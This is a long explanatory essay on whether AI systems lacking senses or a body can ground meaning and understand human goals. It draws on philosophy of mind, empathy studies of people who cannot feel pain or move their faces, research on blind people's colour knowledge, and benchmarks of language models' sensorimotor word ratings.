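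Language supplies much of what the pure thinker lacks. Chalmers next imagines a "thinker/talker", which receives and produces text but has no other senses. Sentences about Obama let it think about him. If someone tells it "That person is hungry", it can think of that particular person as hungry without having seen anyone. But it only partly understands red and bodily action, like Mary in her black-and-white room.

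Text might even count as a sense, in which case a language model already has the contact that it lacks according to the original argument. Chalmers identifies three features of ordinary sensing: input from outside, a rich sensory experience, and a picture-like kind of representation. He counts anything with at least one of these as sensing, so text qualifies because it is input from outside. In Anna's flat, the typed words "I've got flu" did the same job as a skin sensor. This definition is very broad, and someone who thinks sensing requires sensory experience could reject it. But they couldn't then assume that a camera gives a machine a sense, because a camera might not supply experience either.

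### Thirst, pain and wanting company

Chalmers lists "painful" among the concepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully possess. We can work out how his limits apply to thirst and loneliness, though he doesn't discuss either.

| | What a pure thinker could grasp | What text would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | A being can lack something and act until it has enough | The thing is water, and heat and salt increase the need | How a dry mouth feels |
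| Pain | A being can be in a state that it tries to end | Causes, remedies and what people give up for relief | How pain hurts |
| Wanting company | A thinker might want to exchange thoughts with another | Friendship, bereavement, and why a phone call may not be enough | How it feels to have somebody near |

A system without senses misses the most about a person's wish to be rid of pain, because the wish is about the feeling itself. It misses less about wanting company, since much of friendship is talk, jokes and shared memories, which text can convey. But a widower who keeps the radio on all day may want the sound of someone else in the house rather than conversation, and a system that treated company as an exchange of messages would keep trying to chat.

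The missing feelings matter to a system's judgement if they carry information that the text doesn't. Suppose a patient can't drink before an operation, though a drip is giving her all the water she needs. Someone who remembers having a dry mouth might think of wetting her lips. A system that knew only that thirst signals a shortage of water would conclude that she had no reason to be thirsty. But nurses have written about relieving dry mouths in such patients, so a language model that has never had one could still suggest a damp sponge.

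In his debate slides *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. He thought the language models of the time might have the behavior but not the experience. In his view, they needed sensory grounding for some kinds of understanding, but not for thinking in general or for performing well enough on cognitive tasks. Whether they "really" understood beyond that seemed to him, at some point, a question about words.

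### Borrowing meaning from other speakers

People often talk about things they have never sensed. Cappelen and Dever have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, but they can discuss them because other speakers have passed the name on. The chain of speakers leads back to people who have seen the mountains. Language models learn from what such people wrote, so on this view they inherit the connection between the words and the things they name. Matt Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have defended a similar view.

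Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinker/talkers on different planets. One learned the word "water" from people who drink H₂O, and the other learned it from people who drink a different liquid that looks the same. Each uses the word to refer to the liquid on its own planet, even though nothing inside the two differs.

This is a good answer to the objection that a model's words aren't about anything, but referring to something takes very little understanding of it. A four-year-old who says that Daddy is worried about the mortgage is talking about the mortgage, even though she has no idea what would stop him worrying. A language model could likewise refer to thirst without knowing what a thirsty person wants.

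Inherited reference also leaves a system dependent on the people it learns from. To the objection that a model can't check what people tell it by looking for itself, Cappelen and Dever reply that it can compare one person's testimony with another's. That often works, but a model that compared the testimony of past doctors who believed newborns hardly felt pain would have become more confident in their mistake.

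Another reply is that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend this view, and *Agentic Large Language Models* gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that don't rest directly on perception. Text is full of such relations. For example, it links thirst to salt, deserts, hangovers and people who refuse a drink because they are fasting. A system would also use these relations to judge new cases, so they come closer to understanding than inherited reference does.

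But different things can have similar relations. Hunger and thirst both come from going without something, get worse with time, and end when the person takes it in. A system that knew only this couldn't tell which was which. Learning that salty food makes thirst worse would help only if the system knew what salt was, and it would have to learn that from other words, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. A defender of learning from relations alone can answer that enough relations leave only one plausible way of matching words to things. The experiment in which a program paired pictures with words, without being given any example pairs, gives this some support.

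Ramidi and Scharp combine the two replies. They suggest that a system's words have meaning if they stand in the right patterns and those patterns have the right causes. If a random process happened to print a perfect medical textbook, the book would contain the right patterns, but nobody's thirst would have helped produce them. Ramidi and Scharp present this idea as worth taking seriously but don't claim to have established it.

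### Two recent papers, two meanings of grounding

A system can also connect its words to the world by acting and finding out what happens. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that this is enough for intelligence, even if the system has no body. Much depends on how they define their terms:

- An **agent** senses and acts continuously in an environment, which can be entirely digital.
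- **Grounding** gives symbols meaning by tying them, consistently and causally, to things in a reality outside the symbols.
- **Embodiment** is being present in physical space.
- **Intelligence** consists of motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience.

Ma and Narayanan consider the parts of intelligence one by one and conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not embodiment. They argue that motivation requires ranking some situations above others, and that this ranking has to come from outside because symbols alone don't provide one. Prediction needs neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text very well from statistics. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe the results, but it can do this in a digital environment with consistent rules. Learning from experience requires a ranking and feedback,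 and a program can get both from a game.

In one thought experiment, a language model on a server has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It looks for work online, such as fixing code, and sells small programs. A person transfers money for it and gets it past websites that block bots, but the ideas have to come from the model. It compares what each activity earns and does more of those that earn the most. Its concept of profit would then be connected to actual payments.

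The argument shows more about intelligence than about human goals. Ma and Narayanan treat feelings and consciousness as features of human intelligence, and say that an uncaring algorithm could still be intelligent. The money-making model might predict exactly which programs sell without understanding why a bereaved customer wants a refund. Their definition of intelligence also doesn't mention a body, which makes their conclusion easier to reach, and they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to different conclusions. They concede that, without a body, learning how physical things behave would be extremely inefficient and perhaps not feasible in practice.

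A month earlier, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) had reached a far less favourable verdict in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They divide grounding into three parts: sensing and moving in the world, reliable channels that carry information from it, and membership of a community in which people give reasons for what they say and answer for it. A language model has none of these, but it benefits from learning from the text of human writers, who have all three. Floridi and colleagues therefore say that it circumvents the grounding problem rather than solving it.

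They also define when a model's answer is reliable. Let h be a person's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. P_human(h) is the set of statements that a well-informed person in that situation could draw from reliable texts. P_AI(h) is the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that it contains nothing outside the human set. Asked what photosynthesis needs, a model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out water. If it adds "soil", it has hallucinated.

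When people in different situations type the same words, the model can be sure of giving a sound answer only if that answer is sound for all of them. For example, a dehydrated patient and a patient about to have an operation might both ask, "May I have a drink?" Neither "yes" nor "no" is safe for both. The model needs information about who is asking, which it could get from a medical chart but not from having a body of its own.

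Floridi and colleagues draw a diagram in which human experience is an arrow from a person to the world, and they leave this arrow out of the model's route. The diagram makes their position clear but doesn't prove it, since they decided where the arrows go. They think cameras don't add the arrow, because a photograph is just another representation. Current robots don't have it either, in their view, because they process sensor data and have no experience of the world. Training by reward also doesn't make a model a member of the community, because it adjusts the model's parameters without the model accepting or rejecting the reward as a reason.

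One objection is that the human brain also processes signals, which it receives from nerves. If processing signals rules out grounding in robots, it should also rule it out in people, unless conscious experience makes the difference. Floridi and colleagues do appeal to experience, so much of the dispute becomes one about consciousness. Their position on robots is also less firm than it first appears. They use robots to illustrate what a partial solution would look like before rejecting the present ones, and they accept that whether a sufficiently sophisticated robot could have grounding is contentious.

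| | Floridi and colleagues | Ma and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| What grounding requires | Experience of the world, reliable information from it and accountability to other speakers | Consistent causal ties between symbols and something outside them |
| A model that learns only from text | Uses other people's grounding | Left open |
| A model that acts through software and gets feedback | Has more human content to draw on | Can have grounding |
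| A robot | No grounding at present | Can have grounding, but doesn't need the body for it |

Suppose an assistant orders bottled water for Ines, who has arthritis. She replies that she can't open the bottle, so next time it orders one with a flip-up cap, and she drinks it. Ma and Narayanan would count her message as outside feedback that helps ground the assistant's concept of a drink she can use, while Floridi and colleagues would count it as one more piece of human text. They could agree about everything the assistant did and would do next, but disagree about whether to call it grounding.

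### What survives for different systems

Even for a system that receives only text, the original argument claims too much. Harnad himself allows that people can learn some concepts from words, and pure thinkers seem possible. A narrower argument survives:

1. Fully understanding some goals includes knowing how a feeling feels.
2. Knowing how it feels requires the relevant sense, which may be a sense of one's own body.
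3. A system that receives only text has no such sense.
4. So its understanding of those goals is partial.

This argument is strongest for pain and doesn't apply to wanting a train ticket to Leeds. One can also reject its first step, as the discussion of Mary showed. If understanding a goal means judging new cases well, a system's lack of a feeling is a reason to test it carefully, but doesn't show that it will fail.

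A system that also takes in images and sound, and receives the results of its own actions, has ordinary causal contact with cups, doors and faces. It can choose between the water and the ink, so the octopus is no longer a good comparison. If it is a robot, then by Harnad's own account the Chinese room argument doesn't apply to it either. But a camera can show it Ines's cracked lips without giving it any sense of a dry mouth, so the narrower argument still applies to feelings inside the body.

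Someone who thinks that grounding requires conscious experience can extend the argument to all of these systems. On that view, adding more sensors may not help, and Chalmers raises a puzzle about why it should. An image file and a full text description of it can carry the same information, and a model may process them in much the same way. It's hard to see why only one of them would give the model a sensory concept of red. Chalmers leaves the question open, though he leans towards counting the processing of such text as a kind of sensing.

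A system that can act and observe the results can choose what to find out, which a larger collection of pictures doesn't allow. A robot can offer Ines water and ice chips and see which she takes. A chatbot can do some of this too, by asking her which she would like, so text-only systems differ less sharply from the rest than the original argument assumes.

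## How well do people understand feelings and actions their own bodies never had?

Some people have never felt pain. When a friend says her back hurts, they are in something like a machine's position. Other people have never had arms, never moved their faces or never seen a colour. If lacking an experience makes someone a poor judge of other people, researchers should be able to find the effect in these groups and measure its size.

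### Two accounts of how people read each other

Suppose Tom sees his neighbour shut a car door on her finger. On one account, he understands her by mental simulation. He runs his own emotional and motor processes as if the finger were his, and uses the result to judge how she feels. On the other account, he applies a theory learned over the years: car doors are heavy, crushed fingers hurt badly, and people in that much pain want to ice the injury before they talk. Psychologists call this a theory even though Tom has never put it into words.

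The accounts make different predictions about someone who has never felt pain, because she has no pain process to run. If people can understand pain only by simulating it, the neighbour's behaviour should baffle her. If they rely entirely on a learned theory, she should do as well as Tom, provided she has learned the same facts. If they use both, she should do well when there are plenty of clues and worse when there are few.

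Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, set out the same possibilities for concepts in general, and complain that much of the evidence fits more than one of them. In a common type of experiment, people who have just read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread. They may have pictured the bird as they read, but they would also be faster if they had only registered that flying eagles spread their wings. People who have never had an experience can provide a more decisive test.

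### People who can't feel pain

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition that leaves them without ordinary pain from birth. Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, a blog post about the study, gives the details. There were 12 patients, and none of them grimaced or pulled away from pinpricks, hard pinches or a temperature of 50°C on the skin. They and a larger control group did three tasks:

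1. They rated described situations from 1 to 10 for pain, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller.
2. They judged how much pain people were in from their facial expressions.
3. They watched clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, and rated the pain. The clips didn't show the injured people's faces or include their cries.

The patients matched the controls on the descriptions and the faces. Their ratings of the accident clips were lower and varied more, and the clips upset them less.

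These results fit the idea that people use both methods. The patients have heard people talk about dentists all their lives, and anyone can learn to read a grimace. With a silent fall they had neither kind of clue, so they had to work out the pain from the height and the angle, whereas Tom could remember landing on his own back. One of the patients could probably look after Ines, who has arthritis, very well as long as she winced or complained, but might not take a bad fall seriously enough if she made light of it.

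Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about their general tendency to share other people's emotions saw more pain in the faces and the accidents, but the scores made no clear difference among the controls. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people can recognise and sympathise with pain they have never felt, but that without emotional clues they may greatly underestimate it unless they are unusually empathetic. Perhaps patients who care more about others try harder to work out what others feel, though a correlation among 12 people can't establish that.

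It is also unclear how far the lower ratings were mistakes, because the researchers compared the patients' ratings with those of the controls, not with the gymnast's own account of her fall. People who remember their own injuries might overestimate hers.

Danziger and two other colleagues later scanned the brains of 13 such patients and 13 controls as they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*). Researchers had often found that two brain regions, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, respond both when a person is in pain and when she sees someone else in pain, and many took this as a sign of simulation. But the same regions responded in the patients, who had no pain to simulate. Danziger had expected a huge difference between the groups, according to Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel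 mine*.

This doesn't mean the patients shared the pain they saw. Danziger's team suggested that the regions respond to how upsetting a sight is. Grief and social exclusion also activate them, and the patients had experienced both. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions another possibility, that the regions respond to anything important. It also found that when hypnosis dulled people's own pain, their brains responded less to the pain of others, so an ordinary person's pain system does seem to play some part.

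In the controls, but not the patients, stronger activity in the two regions correlated with more bodily arousal. In the patients alone, higher empathy scores correlated with more activity in regions that people use to take someone else's perspective. Danziger told Science News that for these patients the process is "far from automatic". They seem to reach many of the same judgements as other people by a slower route, and a machine might do so too.

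### When an observer's own reaction is wrong

Having felt pain can also mislead an observer if the other person's body works differently. In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety showed 23 volunteers photographs of needles going into hands and cotton buds touching hands. They told the volunteers that some of the hands belonged to patients with a rare neurological disease, who felt pain from the cotton bud but only a light touch from the needle. The other patients felt both in the usual way.

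The volunteers had to imagine what each patient felt. They then either rated the pain from 0 to 100 or judged whether the patient's face, shown neutral or in pain, matched the feeling. The table shows how often they got the faces wrong.

| | Needle | Cotton bud |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the usual reactions | 3% (painful) | 0.6% (painless) |
| Patients with the disease | 8.7% (painless) | 2.7% (painful) |

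The volunteers found the painless needles hardest to judge, taking about 2.1 seconds for those faces, compared with 1.6 or 1.7 seconds for the rest. They also rated the painless needles as more painful than the painless cotton buds, and felt more distress when they looked at them. They knew that the needles didn't hurt, because a screen before each set of pictures showed which patients they were about to see, but their own reaction made it harder to use that knowledge.

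Overriding that reaction involved extra activity in two areas at the front of the brain. One helps people stop a habitual response, and the other helps them distinguish themselves from others. The first also became more closely linked to regions that process emotion. Lamm and colleagues compare this to switching between tasks, because the volunteer has to suppress the rule "needles hurt" and apply the patient's rule instead. Eye tracking in a separate group showed that people weren't simply looking away from the needles. The brain results are less certain than the errors, because the researchers compared many parts of the brain without fully correcting for chance findings.

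The volunteers found the pain from cotton buds much easier to judge. They rated it about the same as ordinary pain from a needle, and just as quickly. Presumably no cotton bud had ever hurt them, but they all knew what pain was. Only its cause was new to them, whereas Danziger's patients lacked the feeling itself.

A machine that can't feel pain has no flinch to suppress, which could be an advantage with an unusual patient. But if it has learned about needles from people, who nearly always describe them as painful, it may have a habit much like the volunteers' and need to override it too.

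Experience can help people understand feelings and actions their own bodies never had. Lamm and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who practised acupuncture saw needles going into people's bodies. The doctors' brains responded mainly in regions involved in control, not in those that respond to pain. *Understanding Empathy Toward Dissimilar Others in Challenging Everyday Interactions* describes earlier work in which physiotherapists empathised more easily with physically impaired people than people without disabilities did. The physiotherapists' advantage probably came from working with such people every day, though people who empathise easily may also be more likely to choose that job.

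### Hands and faces that can't imitate

Some researchers have proposed that people understand actions by simulation as well. Mirror neurons inspired this proposal. These brain cells in monkeys are active both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. On the strongest version of this view, Tom knows that a woman is waving because his brain simulates her arm movement.

*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared 27 controls with eight people born without fully developed arms. Three of the eight had no trace of either arm, and the others had partial limbs, such as hands attached near the shoulders.

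In the first experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. The researchers first showed a third of a second of each clip, then lengthened it in steps. The people born without arms typically recognised the action after 4.3 steps and the controls after 4.7, so those born without arms needed no more information than the controls.

The second experiment used point-light displays, the moving dots that confused several AI models in 2025. Of 20 actions done with the arms, such as fishing, the controls typically named 14, while the seven participants who had legs but not typical arms named 10. Of 20 other actions, such as walking backwards, the controls typically named 17 and those seven participants named 18. The eighth participant, who had no legs either, did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both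 groups named nearly all of them. The participants born without typical arms therefore knew the actions, and had trouble recognising them only when the display gave very little visual detail.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza explain this with a process that has three stages:

1. The visual system breaks what it sees into postures and movements.
2. It compares these with stored descriptions of familiar actions.
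3. If one fits, the observer recalls what she knows about the action, including its usual purpose.

Silent imitation becomes useful when an observer can't make sense of a movement. It may keep the movement in memory for longer while they try to interpret it, much as someone who can't read a letter by sight might recognise it by tracing its shape.

The group had earlier tested five of the same eight people and concluded that vision alone was enough even for the dots, because two of the five did well. It changed that conclusion after testing three more people and re-examining the old results. The conclusion could change again, because the number of people tested is still small.

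Naming an action only requires recognising it, but Vannuscorps and Caramazza also cite studies that tested inference. People who couldn't make certain movements used fine details of those movements to infer what the actor was thinking or what would happen next, and did so as well as controls. Another patient, J.R., gradually lost much of the brain tissue that controls movement, yet his ability to recognise actions stayed normal over three years. But J.R. had used his arms for most of his life, so his case shows only that observers don't need working arms at the time they watch an action.

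Faces matter more for feelings. People with Moebius syndrome are born with paralysed faces and can't smile or frown normally. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) gave 11 of them five difficult tests. These included identifying an expression shown for 150 milliseconds, judging a person's state of mind from the eyes alone, and telling real smiles from fake ones. The controls were 25 highly educated young adults.

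Two people with the syndrome scored in the normal range on all five tests, and one of them had some of the most severe paralysis in the group. That person could make only tiny movements, and the controls couldn't tell which expressions they were attempting. This is good evidence that people can read faces without being able to imitate them.

The other nine failed at least one test, but most ordinary people might too. Passing a test required scoring no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the controls' average. About 80% of ordinary people would pass any one test, but if the tests were unrelated, only a third would pass all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Seven of the nine also did as badly or worse at recognising people by their faces, or at hearing emotion in a voice. Moebius syndrome often affects eyesight and visual processing, which may explain much of their difficulty.

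Other researchers still think that a movable face helps. *Facial Expression Time Processing in Typical Development* reports on 15 people with Moebius syndrome and 38 controls who judged which of two moving expressions was faster. Those with the syndrome did worse, and age made no difference. *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions* describes the few earlier results on emotion recognition in people with the syndrome as inconsistent. In the newest paper, *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition*, Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2026) favour simulation. Both sides could be right, since something can contribute to a skill without being necessary for it. For example, seeing a speaker's lips helps people understand speech in a noisy room, but they can understand the radio without it.

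### Infants and the sticky mittens

All these adults had years to find other ways of understanding people. Young infants haven't had that time, and they constantly see others do things they can't yet do themselves.

In 2005, Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp things reliably, mittens that stuck to toys. Some infants played with the mittens first and then watched an adult reach repeatedly for one of two toys. When the adult switched to the other toy, these infants looked longer, which suggests they had noticed a change of goal. Infants who watched before playing with the mittens showed no such reaction, so playing with them first seems to have changed how infants saw the adult's actions.

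But infants also seem to see goals in movements they could never make. In a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, one-year-olds watched a circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight, as though they expected it to take the easier path. Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported a similar result in 2008 with six- to eight-month-olds and an arm that bent in ways no real arm can.

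Later work suggests that mitten training is less essential than it seemed. In 2019, Shari Liu and colleagues found signs that three-month-olds without the training could understand a reach as aimed at a goal if the object visibly changed when the hand touched it. In a critical review in 2021, Linda van den Berg and Gustaf Gredebäck questioned how much the mitten experiments had established.

In a famous experiment, infants seemed to prefer a shape that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. But when dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment together, in work published in 2024, only about half of the infants chose the helper. This casts doubt on the preference more than on the ability to see goals, since an infant could understand what both shapes were trying to do and like them equally.

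### Colours that blind people have only heard about

Someone born without arms can still watch other people use their hands. Colour is a harder test of understanding without experience, as Ostarek and Bottini point out, because people can perceive it only by sight. People blind from birth have to learn about colours from others.

In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people what colour various things usually are, and how likely two random examples would be to have the same colour. Sighted people agreed with one another more about the usual colours, but blind people judged the chance of a match just as well. They knew that two bananas or two fire engines would probably match and that two pairs of trousers might not, and they gave the same kinds of reasons as sighted people, such as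 how plants grow or why people need to be able to see a vehicle.

Sensible reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer when a fact is missing. Sighted people said that polar bears are white so that they blend in with the snow, while some blind people said that they are black so that they absorb heat. Polar bears do have black skin, but nobody had told the blind people that the fur is white. An AI system could misjudge a man's goals in the same way if nobody had told it that he likes to be left alone when he is ill.

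Ostarek and Bottini cite another study in which blind people didn't seem to know the typical colours of animals. Blind people can't reliably learn these colours from sighted people's conversation, perhaps because speakers leave out what everyone around them can see.

Blind people do better with verbs such as "sparkle" and "glimmer". Their ratings of how similar these words are nearly match those of sighted people. But the ratings depend mainly on how intense and how steady the light is, and sounds can also be intense or steady. Ostarek and Bottini therefore warn that blind people may understand these words through their other senses. The result shows that they can do without sight, but not without any senses at all.

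### Needs that nobody feels

People also can't feel many of their own bodies' needs, so they have to learn about them from others. For example, the feedback loops that keep blood pressure and blood sugar steady mostly work without anyone noticing. People had to dissect corpses to find out how the body is built, and run experiments to discover what hormones do, because they couldn't sense all this directly.

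Sailors with scurvy felt weak and had bleeding gums, but they couldn't tell from these symptoms that they needed vitamin C. The naval surgeon James Lind found in 1747 that oranges and lemons helped, but nobody identified the vitamin until the twentieth century. Feelings can also mislead people. A person with a fever usually wants it to stop, even though a moderate fever can help the body fight an infection.

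These needs are human goals too, but a human body gives an observer little advantage in understanding them. To protect a passenger with a new hip in a crash, a self-driving car or a human driver would need her medical records and a good model of how bones break.

People still rely on feelings when they decide what to do about needs they can't feel. A man with high blood pressure can't feel it, but he can feel the dizziness his tablets cause. Doctors can tell him how much the tablets reduce his risk of a stroke. Whether that is worth being dizzy every morning depends on how bad the dizziness is for him, and a doctor or a machine would have to ask him that.

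### What these people still have

The people in these studies all have human brains, other human feelings and a lifetime of human company, so their successes don't show that a machine without any of these would succeed. Danziger's patients had never been in physical pain, but they had been lonely, frightened and sad. When people born without arms watch hand actions, the brain regions that control their mouths and legs become active. In people blind from birth, parts of the brain that normally handle vision respond to language.

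Growing up around other people may matter as much as having a human brain for understanding feelings one has never had. A child who can't feel pain has parents who shout when she touches the stove and friends who cry when they fall over. She can see at once what upset them and whether a hug helped.

A simple calculation shows why it is risky to generalise from losing one source of information to losing nearly all of them. Suppose an observer has nine independent clues to whether someone is in pain, each right 70% of the time. If she goes with the majority, she will be right about 90% of the time. If she loses two clues, she will still be right 87% of the time, and a small study might not detect the difference. With one clue, she is right 70% of the time, and with none she is guessing. The people in these studies have lost one or two clues. A machine may lack most of them, though it may also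 have others, such as thousands of written accounts of the same injury.

Trott also cautions that the studies of blind people aren't meant to suggest that blind people are like language models. Kim and colleagues think blind people use what they hear to build theories of why things have the colours they do, as well as absorbing patterns from it. The text-analysis programs of the time didn't build such theories, though this may not be true of newer systems.

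The experiments also measured only part of what it takes to understand a goal. Participants judged how much an injury hurt or which expression a face showed. They were not asked what the injured gymnast would have given up for relief, or whether she would rather have finished her routine, and someone who rated her pain correctly could still get those answers wrong.

These people are therefore most useful as counterexamples. Two people with paralysed faces read expressions as well as anyone, which disproves any theory that people must imitate an expression to read it. The studies can't show how much a mind could lose in total, because no known person has lived without any senses. Only testing machines can show how they manage with so little of what people have.

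## How much bodily knowledge do language models get from text and images?

A model trained only on text has never tasted or touched anything, but it has learned from millions of sentences by people who have. Researchers test how much bodily knowledge it has picked up by giving it the questions that psychologists give people, or by comparing its internal representations with human judgements.

Most of these tests are about words and objects rather than goals, but understanding a goal often depends on the same kind of knowledge. For example, a system that doesn't know toast is scratchy may offer it to a man with a sore throat who wants lunch.

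### Learning about lemons from text

Suppose a program goes through a pile of recipes and stories and counts how often three words appear close to "wince" and "sticky".

| | Times near "wince" | Times near "sticky" |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 8 | 1 |
| Vinegar | 6 | 1 |
| Syrup | 1 | 9 |

A common measure of similarity, the cosine, is close to 1 when two rows have nearly the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. For lemon and vinegar it is (8 × 6 + 1 × 1) ÷ (√65 × √37), or 0.999. For lemon and syrup it is 0.23. If the program then reads that lemon juice stings a cut, this similarity gives it some basis for predicting that vinegar will sting too, even if no sentence in the pile mentions it.

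Language models learn by predicting words rather than counting them, but they use the same regularities. This method has trouble with opposites, because people use them in the same kinds of sentence. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BERT, an early text-only model. In the sentence "Hummingbirds are the … birds in the world", BERT gave the missing word a 0.47 probability of being "largest" and only 0.13 of being "smallest". It had learned that the sentence was about size, but not that hummingbirds are small. Writers also leave out obvious facts, so a recipe may tell the cook to squeeze a lemon without mentioning that this is done by hand.

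Even so, language models learn a surprising amount of sensory structure. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave small open models the codes that web designers use for colours, such as #9B081A for a dark red. In the models' middle layers, the colours formed a ring much like the colour wheel derived from people's similarity judgements. Musical pitches formed an arc. Each colour code contains the colour's amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could get part of the ring from the digits alone. Singh and Chopra warn that a similar layout isn't evidence of human-like perception.

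### Rating a flower

The Lancaster norms, a large dataset compiled by psychologists, record how people connect words with their bodies. According to *Words that make SENSE* (2026), 3,500 people rated 39,707 English words for how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. One of the six senses is interoception, the sense of what is going on inside the body.

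Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave the same instructions for about 4,442 words to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The models rated words on sensory and movement features, and on seven features not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is. For "flower", a model might rate how arousing the word is, how much people experience flowers by smell, and how much they do so by moving their torso.

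The simplest comparison checks, for each feature, whether a model ranks the words in the same order as people do. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was above 0.5 on most non-sensory features and significantly lower on sensory and motor features.

People disagree with one another too, so Xu and colleagues also compared how well the models agreed with individual raters with how well those raters agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no credible evidence that a model's agreement was lower.

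| | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 did much better than the others. On sight, touch and actions of the hand and arm, it agreed with individual raters more than they agreed with one another. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because individual ratings vary so erratically that a model that always gave the typical answer would beat most raters.

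Comparing ratings one feature at a time can miss how features combine. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people think of pasta as more like noodles than roses. Xu and colleagues therefore treated each word's ratings as a point in space and compared the distances between words in the models' ratings with those in people's. Overall, agreement was weakest for movement. For OpenAI's models, the sensory distances were only slightly less human-like than the non-sensory ones, while the motor distances were far less human-like. For Google's models, the sensory and motor distances were both far less human-like than the non-sensory ones, with no significant difference between the two.

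Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' weakness on movement. People may rarely describe their movements in writing, in which case more descriptions or film should close the gap. Or concepts of movement may depend more on having moved, and a model might have to act to learn them.

Of the abilities involved in understanding goals, a rating task comes closest to testing recognition. A model that rates coffee highly for smell has detected a connection that people report, but its rating doesn't show whether it could work out what a man who has lost his sense of smell would still enjoy about coffee.

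Interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body, matters most for goals such as drinking or resting. When rating how strongly people connect things with this sense, GPT-4 agreed with individual people nearly as well as they agreed with one another, while the other three models were far behind. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that larger GPT models' ratings were generally closer to people's. But GPT-4o gave higher interoceptive ratings than people do, so a larger model can still misjudge these connections.

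### What pictures add

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not. If training on images caused the newer models' improvement, they should have improved most on features that people associate with sight, such as how easy something is to imagine, and less on others, such as taste. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in both model families. A feature's association with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

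The comparison is suggestive at best, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and Xu and colleagues had few details about how either model was trained.

Yang and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by pairing each text-only model with a vision model built directly on it. They asked 1,400 multiple-choice questions, all in words, about the five outward senses. One was whether frying or steaming fish is louder. Another was whether a person standing with their hands behind their back has their elbows higher or lower than their hips.

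Across four pairs of models, vision raised accuracy by an average of only 2.32 percentage points. In the largest pair, the two 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2, accuracy was 62.32% without vision and 63.89% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the 30 models in the study, at 69.04%, compared with 86% for people. Yang and colleagues had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to suggest questions, which may have given it an advantage.

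Nearly all the models did worst on the visual questions, especially those that required mentally rotating a shape or picturing a posture. A small version of Llama 3.2 got 71% of the non-visual questions right but only 38% of the visual ones. A model may learn from pictures that people know flowers largely by sight, which would help with ratings, without learning to work out where somebody's elbows are. The second ability matters for understanding, because a carer helping George into a shirt has to judge positions without having seen them in a photograph. Developers have since replaced the models in this test, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the systems of late 2026 would do.

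### Knowing when asked

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) covers later models than the four that Xu and colleagues tested. Its 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, taste, emotion and self-motion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 between its ratings and people's. The paper gives two estimates of the highest score a model could be expected to reach, 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so this result is either somewhat below the human level or almost at it.

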